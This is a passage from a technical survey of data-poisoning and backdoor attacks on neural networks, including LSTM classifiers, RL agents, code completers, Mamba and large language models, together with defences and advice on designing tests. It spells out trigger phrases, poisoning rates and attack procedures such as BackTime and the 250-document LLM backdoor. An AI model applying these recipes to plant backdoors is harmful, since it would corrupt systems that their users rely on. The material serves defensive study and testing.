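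These larger losses also depend on inputs that a real system might reject, because the optimised images could contain pixel values outside the range of the clean data. When the researchers clipped them to that range, the MLP's loss at 3% fell from 6.10 points to 3.25. Image files limit pixel values automatically, but a table of measurements may have no such limits. Replacing randomly chosen clean examples with poison, instead of only adding poison, raised the loss only slightly, from 6.10 points to 6.35.

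*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) instead uses target models to estimate how hard one particular test example is to poison. It searches for parameters that misclassify the example and bases the estimate on them.

### Better estimates of the Hessian

TGDA's weak point is its treatment of $H^{-1}$. In *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) measured the error of common approximations to the inverse in a linear regression with 100 examples. With 10 parameters, ten rounds of conjugate gradient gave an error of less than 0.1%. With 500 parameters, the error was about 8% after ten rounds and 30% after three. Ignoring the Hessian, as some fast methods do, gave an error of 49%.

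They replaced conjugate gradient with KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer separately. For a fully connected layer, it stores two small matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other describing how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer of 784 by 784 weights, each matrix is 784 by 784, whereas the layer's full block of the Hessian would have more than 600,000 rows. The program adds a small constant to each small matrix for stability, then inverts it.

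With 3% poison on MNIST, this change raised the MLP's loss from 1.48 to 3.99 points and cut the attack time from 7.3 to 3.2 hours. The loss rose from 2.78 to 5.40 points for logistic regression and from 2.04 to 3.44 points for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The results are averages over five runs. The attacker's goal and the amount of poison stayed the same, so the earlier figures were the result of a poor solution to the attacker's problem.

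The table collects the results for three-layer MLPs on MNIST, all with 3% added poison and about 98% clean accuracy.

| Attack | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|
| Label flips | 0.05 |
| Back-gradient | 0.37 |
| TGDA | 1.50 |
| Gradient Canceling, pixels clipped to the normal range | 3.25 |
| TGDA with KFAC | 3.99 |
| Gradient Canceling, pixels unrestricted | 6.10 |
| Gradient Canceling, pixels unrestricted, target weights halved | 9.29 |

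Within four years, the known damage from the same amount of poison grew from 1.5 points to between 3 and 9, depending on what inputs the system accepts. Nobody has shown that 9.29 points is the maximum. Exact answers are becoming available for simpler models. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) uses global optimisation to find the poison that most increases the loss on the clean training data. The method relies on the convexity of logistic regression and does not extend to an MLP.

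### Switching off hidden units

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, attacked a weakness of MLPs that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common activation function that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A unit whose input is negative for every example outputs zero and receives no gradient, so it may never recover.

The attacker puts a local copy of the network into a bad state, either by choosing which examples to train it on first or by rearranging its weights. They record the gradient that real images of one digit produce in that state, and construct synthetic images whose gradients point in the same direction. They then add 200 of these synthetic images, all labelled as that digit, to MNIST's 60,000 images. The victim trains a network from its own random weights and shuffles the data.

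After five epochs, a clean network scored about 96%. The poisoned network scored about 86–88% for nine of the ten choices of digit with the first version of the attack, and for eight of the ten with the second. The poison was only 0.33% the size of the clean set, so this attack looks far more damaging than any other attack on an MLP described here.

These results are tentative, though, because each comes from a single run and the test stopped after five epochs. Some of the poisoned networks recovered within that time. In the second version, poison labelled as 6s held accuracy at 86–87% for four epochs, but accuracy rose to 94–95% in the fifth. Adding 200 images for every digit, ten times as much poison, left the network close to its clean accuracy in both versions.

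The size of the drop suggests that the network may instead be failing to recognise one digit. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set, so a network that missed one digit entirely and recognised the other nine normally would score about 86%. The sudden recoveries would fit a network that starts to recognise the missing digit. Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which can't distinguish this from general damage. Repeating the experiment with ten seeds, 100 epochs and a separate error rate for each digit would take little computing and would show whether the attack does lasting harm.

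### Choosing the data, the retraining and the budget

A test should use a training set as large as the real system's. The 2017 experiment is a realistic model for a spam filter that learns separately from each customer's first 100 emails. For a system trained on 50,000 examples, a sample of 1,000 is useful for checking the attack code but not for estimating the damage. If training on the full set takes too much compute, the tester can repeat the attack at a fixed poison fraction on, say, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 examples and measure how quickly the damage falls as the training set grows. The report should give the number of poison points as well as the fraction.

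The attacker's validation examples must be separate from the final test set. Otherwise the attacker fits the poison to the same examples used to measure its effect, and the result describes an attacker who knows the test data. The amount of validation data also matters. The spam test gave the attacker a generous amount, with four times as many emails for scoring the poison as the victim had for training.

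After the attack, the tester should discard the network used to craft the poison and train new ones from scratch. The old network adapted to the poison as it changed, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of a network trained on the finished poison from the start. The new networks need the same training schedule as the clean baseline, because an undertrained network loses accuracy even without poison. In 2022, Lu and colleagues trained both the clean and poisoned networks for 100 epochs. As in tests of random flips, the tester should use several sets of starting weights and record accuracy after every epoch, which would show any recovery like the one Li and colleagues observed.

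Two controls help interpret the results. One adds the same number of clean examples, to measure how much accuracy varies without an attack. The other adds the poison's starting points before optimisation, with the labels the attacker gave them. If the finished poison does no more harm than its starting points, the optimisation has failed, and the test doesn't show how the network would fare against better-optimised poison.

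The computing budget is harder to set, since an attack may fail only because the attacker is weak. More computation on the same attack does not always help. Giving TGDA 20 generator steps for each victim step, instead of one generator step for every 20 victim steps, took about ten times as much computation and raised the MLP's loss only from 1.50 points to 1.71. Changing how the Hessian was approximated added 2.5 points and saved time. A tester with a few days of computing should therefore try different attacks before running any one of them for longer.

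For an MLP of about a million parameters, a reasonable minimum is Gradient Canceling with several target models and TGDA with KFAC, both restricted to inputs that the real system would accept. Crafting poison on a second architecture is also worthwhile, since a convolutional network's poison transferred so well to the MLP. For a network with a few hundred parameters, back-gradient optimisation needs little enough computation to add. The tester should report the worst result as damage that an attacker can already achieve, then double the budget of the most harmful attack to see whether the damage is still rising. If it is, the search is incomplete and the figure certainly underestimates the worst case.

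## Testing recurrent networks that read text or choose actions

The crafted images in the previous section came from many small changes to pixel values. An attacker cannot change a word by 1%, so poisoning a recurrent text classifier usually means inserting a fixed phrase into some training texts and giving those texts a false label. This creates a backdoor that the phrase triggers.

### How a trigger stays in memory

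An MLP that takes a text as a fixed list of words has separate weights for each position. If it learns to respond to a trigger at position 10, it does not automatically respond to the same trigger at position 200. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so what it learns about a phrase in one place carries over to others, and the attacker can put the trigger wherever it looks natural.

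The network then has to retain the trigger until it makes its decision. In an LSTM, this depends on the forget gate. If the gate stays at $f$ for $n$ steps, a share $f^n$ of the original memory remains.

| Forget gate | Left after 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 0.6% | 0.0003% |
| 0.99 | 61% | 37% | 8% |
| 0.999 | 95% | 90% | 78% |

The forget gate has to stay at about 0.997 for half of a memory to remain after 250 steps. Training can teach the network to hold one entry of its memory almost unchanged after the trigger and let the others fade. Later words can still change that entry through the input gate, so a high forget-gate value does not guarantee that the memory of the trigger survives.

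Many text classifiers use a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text once from each end and passes both final states to the output layers. In a text of 500 words, a trigger is therefore at most about 250 steps from the nearer end. With a forget gate of 0.99, at least 8% of the memory of the trigger remains after that distance, compared with 0.7% after 500 steps.

A classifier normally clears its memory before each new text, so a trigger in one text cannot affect how it classifies the next. A network that controls a machine may run much longer without a reset.

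### A sentence as the trigger

In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) attacked a bidirectional LSTM that classified film reviews from IMDb. The network had 128 hidden units and used pre-trained word vectors. They trained it on 10,000 reviews, half positive and half negative, and tested it on another 10,000. The attacker knew nothing about the network and had only a small part of the training data.

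The attacker inserted a trigger sentence at a random position in each negative review chosen for poisoning, sometimes in the middle of another sentence, and changed the label to positive. The shortest trigger was "I watched this 3D movie", and two longer versions added details such as "with my friends" and "last Friday". The researchers added the poisoned reviews to the training set, trained the network, and measured how many of 300 negative test reviews containing the trigger it classified as positive. The table gives averages over five runs.

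| Poisoned reviews added | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 (1%) | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 200 (2%) | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 300 (3%) | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| 500 (5%) | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Clean accuracy was 84.5% without poison and between 83.5% and 84.4% with it. A drop this small would be easy to mistake for ordinary variation between training runs.

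The often-quoted success rate of 95% at 1% poisoning applies only to the 15-word trigger. Trigger length affected success at low poisoning rates but had almost no effect above 2%. The experiment does not isolate length, because each longer trigger contains the shorter ones and adds words that may be rarer in film reviews. The success rates also include mistakes the network would make without poisoning. A clean network with 84.5% accuracy already misclassifies roughly 15% of negative reviews as positive, if its errors fall evenly on both classes.

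In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) tried a similar attack on a smaller LSTM with 32 units. They inserted "He is a strong actor" into training reviews and labelled those reviews negative. On IMDb, the attack always succeeded when they poisoned at least 3% of the training set. On SST, a much smaller data set of shorter texts, the version with "powerful" in place of "strong" failed on the LSTM at every rate from 1% to 15%. A high success rate on one data set therefore doesn't reliably predict success on another.

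Yavuz and Gursoy found that triggers generally worked better when the trigger word was rare in the original data. This is to be expected, because clean reviews that contain the word can dilute the effect of the poisoned labels. Suppose a word already occurs in 500 clean reviews, half of them negative. Adding 100 poisoned reviews that contain the word and are labeled negative raises the negative share from 50% to only 58%. If the word occurs in no clean reviews, all 100 reviews that contain it are labeled negative.

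They also ran triggered test reviews through a paraphrasing program. On IMDb, the LSTM still classified every one as negative. This suggests that the backdoor does not depend on the exact phrase, but the paraphraser might change long reviews in a way that makes the LSTM classify them as negative regardless of the trigger. A test with paraphrased reviews that never contained the trigger is needed to rule this out.

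Later attackers replaced fixed words with less visible triggers. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists sentence structure, writing style and the prompt itself as examples. Researchers still use inserted phrases to test defences. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests its defence against a rare word, a fixed phrase and an unusual sentence structure, each inserted into 10% of the samples outside the target class. That is ten times the rate at which Dai and Chen's longest trigger reached 95%, so success in these tests may be weak evidence that a defence would stop an attacker who uses less poison.

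### Finding the trigger words

The same two researchers developed a defence called Backdoor Keyword Identification. Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, assume that the defender has the poisoned network and its training data, but no trusted data and no knowledge of the trigger. Their method relies on the fact that a word that decides the prediction has to change the LSTM's hidden state a great deal. They give word $i$ in a text of $l$ words the score

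$$f(w_i) = \lVert h_i - h_{i-1}\rVert_\infty + \lVert h_l - h'_{l,i}\rVert_\infty$$

The first term measures how much the hidden state changes when the network reads the word. The second measures how much the final hidden state changes, to $h'_{l,i}$, if the defender deletes the word and runs the text again. In both terms, the double bars denote the largest change in any single entry.

The defender then proceeds as follows.

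1. Keep the five highest-scoring words from each training text as its keywords.

2. For each combination of a keyword and a label, record the number of texts $N$ that produced it and its average score $\bar f$.

3. Rank the combinations by

$$g = \bar f \cdot \log_{10} N \cdot \log_{10}\frac{(0.1\,n)^2}{N}$$

where $n$ is the number of training texts.

4. Delete every text that has the top-ranked word among its five keywords, and train a new network on the rest.

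The two logarithms make it harder for a very rare word to rank first because of a few extreme scores. With 25,000 reviews, their product is 11.1 for a keyword found in 500 reviews and 4.3 for one found in five. The rarer word would need an average score 2.6 times as high to rank first.

Chen and Dai tested the method on four data sets, with six trigger sentences on each, including "time flies like an arrow" and "no cross, no crown".

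| Data set | Poison added | Attack success before | Poison removed | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 2% | 98.0–99.8% | 98.0–100% | 9.7–14.7% |
| DBpedia articles | 2% | 97.4–100% | 97.5–100% | 0–2.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | 3% | 92.6–96.5% | 91.8–99.8% | 1.0–2.5% |
| Reuters news | 4% | 97.5–99.9% | 95.0–100% | 0.3–11.7% |

Most or all of the remaining attack successes on IMDb are probably ordinary errors, since even the unpoisoned classifier misclassified 13.3% of test reviews.

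At least 90% of the deleted texts were poisoned in every test. The worst case was the trigger sentence "it's never too late to mend" on IMDb, where the method chose the common word "late" and deleted about 50 clean reviews along with 500 poisoned ones. Scoring pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words reduced such mistakes, but in one test it removed only 82.6% of the poisoned texts.

The method always flags something as suspicious, even when the data are clean. On unpoisoned data it deleted 0.9% of the IMDb reviews and 6.9% of the DBpedia articles, which is almost as many articles as one of DBpedia's 14 classes contains. Accuracy on DBpedia fell by only one point, so the deletions can't have removed a whole class. Still, a defender with a rare class should check which texts the method removes.

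Chen and Dai also assume that the attacker plants only one backdoor. An attacker could instead use five trigger sentences with no important words in common and put each into 100 reviews. Deleting the texts for one keyword would leave most of the other 400. The defender could run the method again, but would need a rule for when to stop, because each run after the poison is gone would delete more good texts. The method could also miss a trigger based on sentence structure, because such a trigger may not repeat any particular word across the poisoned texts.

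Scoring the reviews takes a moderate amount of computation with a small LSTM. IMDb reviews average 231 words, so scoring all 25,000 takes nearly six million forward runs of the network, one for each deleted word. These runs involve no training, and the program can process many at once.

### Agents that remember a trigger

Unlike a text classifier, which makes one decision per text, an agent makes a series of decisions, and its memory can carry a trigger from one to the next. Yang, Iyer and colleagues showed this in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models* (2019) with an LSTM agent that crosses a grid while avoiding holes. The agent sees only the squares next to it. Normally it heads for the user's destination in the top right corner. If a coloured patch appears in its view for a single step, it heads for the attacker's destination in the top left, even after the patch has gone.

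They trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives rewards. In some training runs no trigger appeared, and the agent earned the reward by reaching the user's destination. In others the trigger appeared at a random step, and from then on only reaching the attacker's destination earned the reward. The agent had two LSTM layers, with 64 and 32 units, and trained on 17 × 17 grids with 30 holes. The table shows how often it reached the intended destination on other grids. The intended destination is the user's in the first two result columns and the attacker's in the last.

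| Grid and holes | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 7 holes | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 15 × 15, 15 holes | 98.6% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| 19 × 19, 19 holes | 99.5% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| 23 × 23, no holes | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 27 × 27, 27 holes | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

The agent scored zero on the empty 23 × 23 grid because it went to the attacker's destination without ever seeing the trigger. An empty grid is the same every time, so the 1,000 trials there repeated a single failure, but the drop to 79.5% on the 27 × 27 grids suggests that the problem is not limited to that grid. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary sequences of observations could switch the backdoor on or off by accident, mostly on grids unlike those used in training. Testing an agent in unfamiliar conditions may therefore reveal a backdoor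 even if the tester doesn't know its trigger.

The researchers also found that some memory cells in both agents reacted briefly to the patch and then returned to normal. Only the backdoored agent had cells whose values stayed shifted long afterwards. When the researchers changed the values of some of these cells, the agent switched destinations but still avoided the holes. The cells seemed to store the agent's goal separately from its ability to move around.

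This suggests a defence of monitoring the memory and resetting it if a cell stays outside its normal range. Yang and colleagues warn that a clean agent might also need a lasting change in memory, for example to make a long detour, so a shifted cell would not prove that an agent has a backdoor. Crossing the experiment's 27 × 27 grid takes at least 26 moves, so the results show that memory can last for tens of steps, but not whether it can last for thousands.

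*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to two-player games between simulated robots. The trigger is an action by the opponent, such as standing still for a while, so the attacker does not need to tamper with what the victim sees. Because an LSTM's memory fades, the researchers wanted the victim to lose quickly after the trigger. They first reversed an agent's rewards and penalized every step it survived, which trained it to lose. They then recorded games in which an agent that tried to win played until the trigger appeared, and the losing agent took over afterwards. Finally, they trained a two-layer LSTM to imitate these recordings.

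| Game | Wins without trigger | Wins with trigger | Ties without trigger | Ties with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, four-legged robots | 49.9% | 23.8% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| Race, humanoid robots | 47.1% | 9.9% | 0.7% | 69.3% |
| Blocking game | 49.9% | 17.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 42.2% | 54.7% |

The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points, but it did not always make the victim lose. In the humanoid race, most games became ties, and the victim's losses fell from 52.2% to 20.8%. An attacker who needed the opponent to win would find this backdoor less useful than the fall in wins suggests.

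Further training on 1,000 normal matches weakened the backdoor in three of the games but did not remove it. The network's win rate with the trigger rose by 7 to 15 points in those games and fell by 5 in the humanoid race. Wang and colleagues suggest that normal matches contain the trigger too rarely for the network to unlearn its response.

In both studies, the attacker controls training, which gives more power than poisoning the data does. The attacker sets the rewards in Yang and colleagues' study, and trains the whole network and hands it to the user in Wang and colleagues' study. The results apply directly to someone who downloads a finished agent or pays a contractor to train one, but they are weaker evidence about the risk to someone who trains an agent on partly untrusted data.

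The last stage of Wang and colleagues' method is imitation learning, which is ordinary supervised training on recorded games, so an attacker who supplied recordings to someone else's training set could in principle plant the same backdoor. The attacker would need many recordings, though. In the four-legged race, the victim still won 44.2% of games with the trigger when 10% of the training data was poisoned, and 26.0% when 40% was.

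### Poisoned code completion

Code completers suggest the next piece of a program as a developer types. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned two of them by adding files to the public code they train on. One was Pythia, an LSTM that Microsoft had used in a programming tool. The other was based on GPT-2, a transformer, which uses earlier text directly instead of carrying a hidden state.

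The trigger is a situation that arises in ordinary work, such as a line where the developer has to choose a security setting, so this attacker does not have to insert one later. The researchers tried to make the systems suggest SSLv3, an outdated protocol for secure connections, and ECB, a weak way of encrypting data. There are no separate labels, because the target is the next piece of code. Most attacks used 800 files with the insecure choice, along with other files that kept the poisoned system accurate on related code.

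In a second version, the attacker targeted a single project. The poisoned files used the insecure setting only after a line typical of that project, such as the name of one of its modules, and a safe one otherwise. That line may be far from the setting, so a recurrent completer has to retain it. The table shows how often the insecure setting was the top suggestion after the attacks. Before them, the rate was below 4%.

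| System and setting | Attack on all projects | Attack on one project: that project | Attack on one project: other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 39.5% | 96.7% | 11.7% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 90.5% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-2, ECB | 100% | 49.5% | 22.0% |

Accuracy on other completions did not fall. The right completion was among Pythia's top five suggestions in 88.5% of cases before the attacks and in 88.5–88.8% afterwards.

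The attack's failure with ECB is only weak evidence that the LSTM is safer than the transformer. Developers see the top five suggestions, and when the attack covered all projects, the share of cases with ECB among those five rose from 72.8% to 91.8%. The version of Pythia tested also had only eight units in each LSTM layer, so the results are weak evidence of how a larger recurrent completer would behave. Attacks on a single project were tested on just three projects for each setting.

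The defences worked poorly on the LSTM. Activation clustering, which sorts training examples into two groups by the network's internal response to them, caught nearly all the poisoned files but also flagged 34% to 88% of the clean ones, even though the researchers gave the defender some of the attacker's files. Fine-pruning, which removes rarely used units and then trains the network further on clean data, reduced SSLv3 from 96.7% to 33.3% in the attacked projects, but it also lowered the rate of correct top-five completions by about seven percentage points.

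An attacker can poison a public code collection with some effort but without breaking into any system. Some websites sell stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and Schuster and colleagues report that 600 stars were enough to place a project among the top 5,000 in Python.

### Attacks on prompts that share the name

State-space models such as Mamba are a newer kind of language model that also carries a hidden state from step to step. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) describes an attack that adds a short phrase to the prompt of a trained model. Despite the name, this is not data poisoning, because the attacker doesn't change the training data.

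Mamba updates its state by

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t$$

where the factor $\bar A_t$ depends on the current input and acts much like a forget gate. The attacker looks for words that make this factor small. If it fell to 0.3 for six steps, only 0.07% of the earlier memory would remain. A backdoor needs the network to remember the trigger, whereas this attack makes the model forget what came before it.

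The researchers asked Mamba true-or-false questions about research abstracts that appeared earlier in the prompt. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect answers, Mamba scored 0.24 without an attack and an average of 0.09 across seven attack phrases. Cleaning the training data would not prevent this attack, because the data contain no poison.

Published tests of training-data poisoning on state-space language models are hard to find. The LSTM results suggest that these models could learn a persistent trigger, because they too apply the same learned rule at every step and can keep information for a long time, but this still needs to be tested.

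### Whether the count or the fraction matters

Researchers have tested transformers at much larger scales. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, a trigger phrase and then random words, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

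They found the same pattern when they trained existing models further to refuse harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

This differs from the attacks on general accuracy in the previous section, which weakened as the training set grew even with the poisoned fraction held constant. A likely reason is that clean examples counteract those attacks by showing the correct answer for the same kinds of input, whereas more clean text without the trigger does little to weaken a backdoor's link between the trigger and the attacker's answer. If the trigger is a common word, the number of clean examples that pair it with the correct answer should still grow with the training set.

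These studies don't establish that a few hundred poisoned texts are enough for any LSTM. The LSTM results are consistent with that claim, since Dai and Chen reached success rates of 97–98% with 200 poisoned reviews and Chen and Dai used between about 260 and 500 texts. But Dai and Chen kept the clean set at 10,000 reviews, so the number and fraction of poisoned reviews rose together and their effects can't be separated. Souly and colleagues tested only transformers, all thousands of times larger than these LSTMs.

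### Designing the test

A small experiment can show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned texts or on their share of the data. The tester adds the same 100 poisoned texts to clean sets of, say, 2,500, 10,000 and 40,000 texts and trains several networks on each. The number of passes through the data has to stay the same so that every network trains on each poisoned text equally often. If success stays about the same across the three sets, the owner should limit the number of texts that one contributor can add, because a limit of 1% would allow more poison as the data set grew. If success falls as the sets get larger, a percentage is a more reasonable limit.

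A test of an LSTM text classifier also needs the following checks.

- Run the triggered texts through a clean network. The difference between its error rate and the poisoned network's success rate is the effect of the backdoor. This also catches a trigger phrase that already sounds positive or negative.

- Put the trigger at fixed distances from the end of the text, such as 0, 50, 100, 200 and 400 words, and report each result separately. Dai and Chen give one average over positions, which could hide a backdoor that fails in the middle of long texts.

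- Try phrases that resemble the trigger, such as "I watched this old movie". Souly and colleagues did this with similar-looking triggers. If near matches also work, ordinary users may set off the backdoor by accident, and the owner has a better chance of noticing it.

- Use at least two trigger phrases, one with rare words and one with common words. The rare one shows how little poison may be enough, and the common one is harder to find by searching for unusual words.

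For an agent, the tester should show the trigger for one step and follow the agent until the end of the task, then repeat the run with a memory reset shortly after the trigger. If the reset restores normal behaviour, the hidden state was storing the trigger. The owner could then limit the damage by resetting the memory at regular intervals, provided the task does not require remembering anything for longer than one interval.

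## Testing recurrent networks that forecast or detect anomalies

A forecaster learns from a recorded series, such as hourly electricity demand, so an attacker has to falsify readings instead of flipping labels. The training program slides a window along the series. At each position, the first part of the window is the input and the rest is the target. Each false reading becomes part of the input in some windows and part of the target in others.

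### How many windows one false reading enters

Suppose a network reads 96 steps and predicts the next 96, and the window moves one step at a time. A reading far from both ends of the series enters 192 windows, 96 times as input and 96 times as target. A run of $k$ false readings enters

$$L + H + k - 1$$

windows, where $L$ is the length of the input and $H$ the length of the forecast. Ten false readings in a row enter 201 windows. In 96 of these they appear only in the input, in 96 only in the target, and in nine the run straddles the boundary.

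The poisoning fraction therefore depends on whether the tester counts readings or windows. In a series of 10,000 steps, ten consecutive false readings are 0.1% of the data, but the 201 windows that contain them are 2% of the 9,809 training windows. If the attacker places the ten readings at least 192 steps apart, they enter 1,920 windows, almost 20% of the total, each with only one false value.

Poisoned values can appear in many training windows and still do little damage. A network trained on squared error learns roughly the average of what followed similar inputs, so a few false rush hours among hundreds of real ones barely change its forecasts. A backdoor with a rare trigger avoids this dilution, as it does in text.

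The count also applies only if a recurrent network clears its hidden state between windows. If training carries the state over, a false reading can affect later windows that don't contain it.

### Rare purchases as triggers

Only one study in this section attacked LSTMs, and those were classifiers with one label per sequence. In *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues, 2024), the networks read a bank customer's purchases as a list of merchant codes and predicted whether the customer would leave the bank, which of two age groups they belonged to, or whether they were married. One attacked network was an LSTM with 128 units. Another added attention, which lets the output draw on every hidden state rather than only the last.

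The attacker altered 10% of the training sequences by adding one or two rare merchant codes at the end and flipping their labels. In most runs, this created a working backdoor and left accuracy on clean sequences about the same. Common codes worked too, though the attacker needed four or five of them.

On the age data, where sequences had 700 to 900 purchases, the LSTM responded only to a trigger at the very end. On the customer-loss data, where half the sequences had fewer than 90 purchases, the trigger worked in any position. Ermilova and colleagues suggest that the recurrent architecture may cause this dependence on position. The forget gate is a plausible mechanism, since a gate that stays at 0.99 keeps only 0.03% of a memory after 800 steps.

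The table gives LSTM results only for a variant called weight poisoning. The attacker starts from a clean network and uses poisoned sequences to retrain only the numbers that represent the two trigger codes. This requires access to the model, so it is more than data poisoning. The third column gives the share of reversed labels to expect from ordinary errors alone.

| Network and task | Clean accuracy | Reversed label expected without a backdoor | Reversed label with the trigger |
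|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, leaving the bank | 54.8% | 45.2% | 53.4% |
| LSTM, age group | 58.4% | 41.6% | 76.4% |
| LSTM, marital status | 63.2% | 36.8% | 86.3% |
| LSTM with attention, leaving the bank | 62.2% | 37.8% | 40.8% |
| LSTM with attention, age group | 63.2% | 36.8% | 59.8% |
| LSTM with attention, marital status | 63.2% | 36.8% | 81.5% |

The clean networks performed poorly. When the plain LSTM ranked customers by marital status, its area under the ROC curve was 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is hard to reconcile with its 63.2% accuracy on classes of nearly equal size. The strongest result in the table may therefore come from a network that had learned almost nothing about its task. Such a network has few learned features that could counteract a trigger.

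### Planting a false future

In forecasting, attackers write both the trigger and the future values they want the model to predict into the recorded series. The BackTime attack (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *BACKTIME*) does this with several parallel series, or channels, such as the readings of hundreds of road sensors.

1. The attacker trains a surrogate forecaster on clean data and picks the 3% of time steps where its errors are largest. A preliminary experiment had shown that forecasts there were easier to redirect.

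2. A second network generates a four-step trigger from the readings just before it. The attacker limits the trigger to 0.2 standard deviations so that it does not stand out.

3. The attacker writes the trigger into 30% of the channels and overwrites the next seven steps with a chosen pattern, such as a rise and fall.

4. The attacker alternately trains the surrogate on the poisoned series and improves the trigger generator, which gives an approximate solution to the bilevel problem.

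Each of the chosen 3% of steps leads to 11 false readings, so the attack can alter up to a third of an attacked channel. Inputs and forecasts were each 12 steps long, so each run of false readings overlaps 34 windows. A run starts every 33 steps on average, so evenly spaced runs would put false data into every window of the channel. But only seven of the 34 windows have the whole trigger in the input and at least part of the pattern in the target, and only one of those seven has the whole pattern in the target.

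The table gives mean absolute errors on PEMS03, a set of traffic counts from 358 sensors. The last three columns measure how far the forecast was from the attacker's pattern, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The clean network's inputs contained no trigger.

| Victim | Ordinary error, clean network | Ordinary error, BackTime | Distance from pattern, clean network | Distance, random trigger | Distance, BackTime |
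|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer (transformer) | 15.78 | 16.34 | 39.86 | 15.70 | 14.05 |
| Autoformer (transformer) | 16.03 | 17.12 | 38.38 | 20.98 | 17.68 |
| TimesNet (convolutional) | 20.00 | 21.23 | 28.63 | 29.30 | 20.83 |

A fixed random trigger worked almost as well as the optimised one on FEDformer, which was also the surrogate model, but it did not work at all on TimesNet. An attacker may need very little skill against some forecasters.

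BackTime moves long forecasts only slightly towards the attacker's target. In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own attack, also called BadTime, on forecasts of 96 steps. Averaged over six forecasters and seven data sets, the distance from the target on standardised data was 0.725 without an attack, 0.673 with BackTime and 0.288 with BadTime. For TimesNet forecasts of 720 steps on one data set, the distances were 0.960, 0.857 and 0.505. Forecasts on clean inputs stayed almost as accurate as before.

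BadTime puts parts of the trigger into the channels that most influence the target channel, and times each part by the delay at which its channel correlates most strongly with the target. The attack depends on an attacker who trains the model for the victim. This attacker can change one window without changing neighbouring windows that contain the same readings, and can give the poisoned windows extra weight in the loss. Someone who can only edit the recorded series can do neither, so the results overstate the danger from poisoned data alone.

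BadTime attacked two transformers, one convolutional network, two models built from MLP layers, and Mamba, the state-space model from the previous section. None of these was an LSTM, and Mamba comes closest to a recurrent network. BackTime had no effect on Mamba on average, while BadTime reduced the distance from 0.710 to 0.332. A model with a fading memory can therefore learn this kind of backdoor, at least when the attacker controls training.

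An owner who receives a model from an outside trainer can train it further on clean data. In tests on TimesNet, this reduced BadTime's effect by 86–94% when the owner used half of the original training data, but by only 18–52% with 5% of the data.

### Looking for the planted pattern

Triggers can take many forms, but the attacker always has to show the network the false future. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) base a defence on this in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*. Let $Y_0$ be the natural continuation of a series after an input $x$ that contains the trigger, and $\Delta$ the change that the attacker made to it. The forecast that minimises squared error then satisfies

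$$f^*(x) - \mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid x]$$

The attacker can vary the planted patterns, but if the changes that follow triggered inputs average to zero, the network learns no backdoor of this kind. The patterns must therefore share a part that recurs, and a defender can search for it.

The SafeTime defence first looks for movements that are unusual for the time of day. It then checks whether the shapes around these moments resemble one another more than shapes at the same hour on other days do, which prevents it from flagging every morning rush hour. For each suspicious channel, it also checks whether the resemblance remains after accounting for the other channels. Finally, it replaces all the training targets of the flagged channels with estimates from the unflagged ones. It leaves the inputs unchanged, so the network trains on triggers followed by ordinary future values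 and learns to ignore the triggers.

The next table shows the results against BackTime and TDBA, a later attack in which the pattern can start some time after the trigger. An attack counts as successful when the forecast is closer to the attacker's pattern than to the true future values. Each figure is the success rate with the trigger minus the rate without it, averaged over five data sets and six forecasters.

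| Training | BackTime | TDBA |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, no defence | 64.4 points | 18.5 points |
| Poisoned data, TimeGuard (an earlier defence) | 18.1 points | 21.1 points |
| Poisoned data, SafeTime | 1.3 points | 3.0 points |
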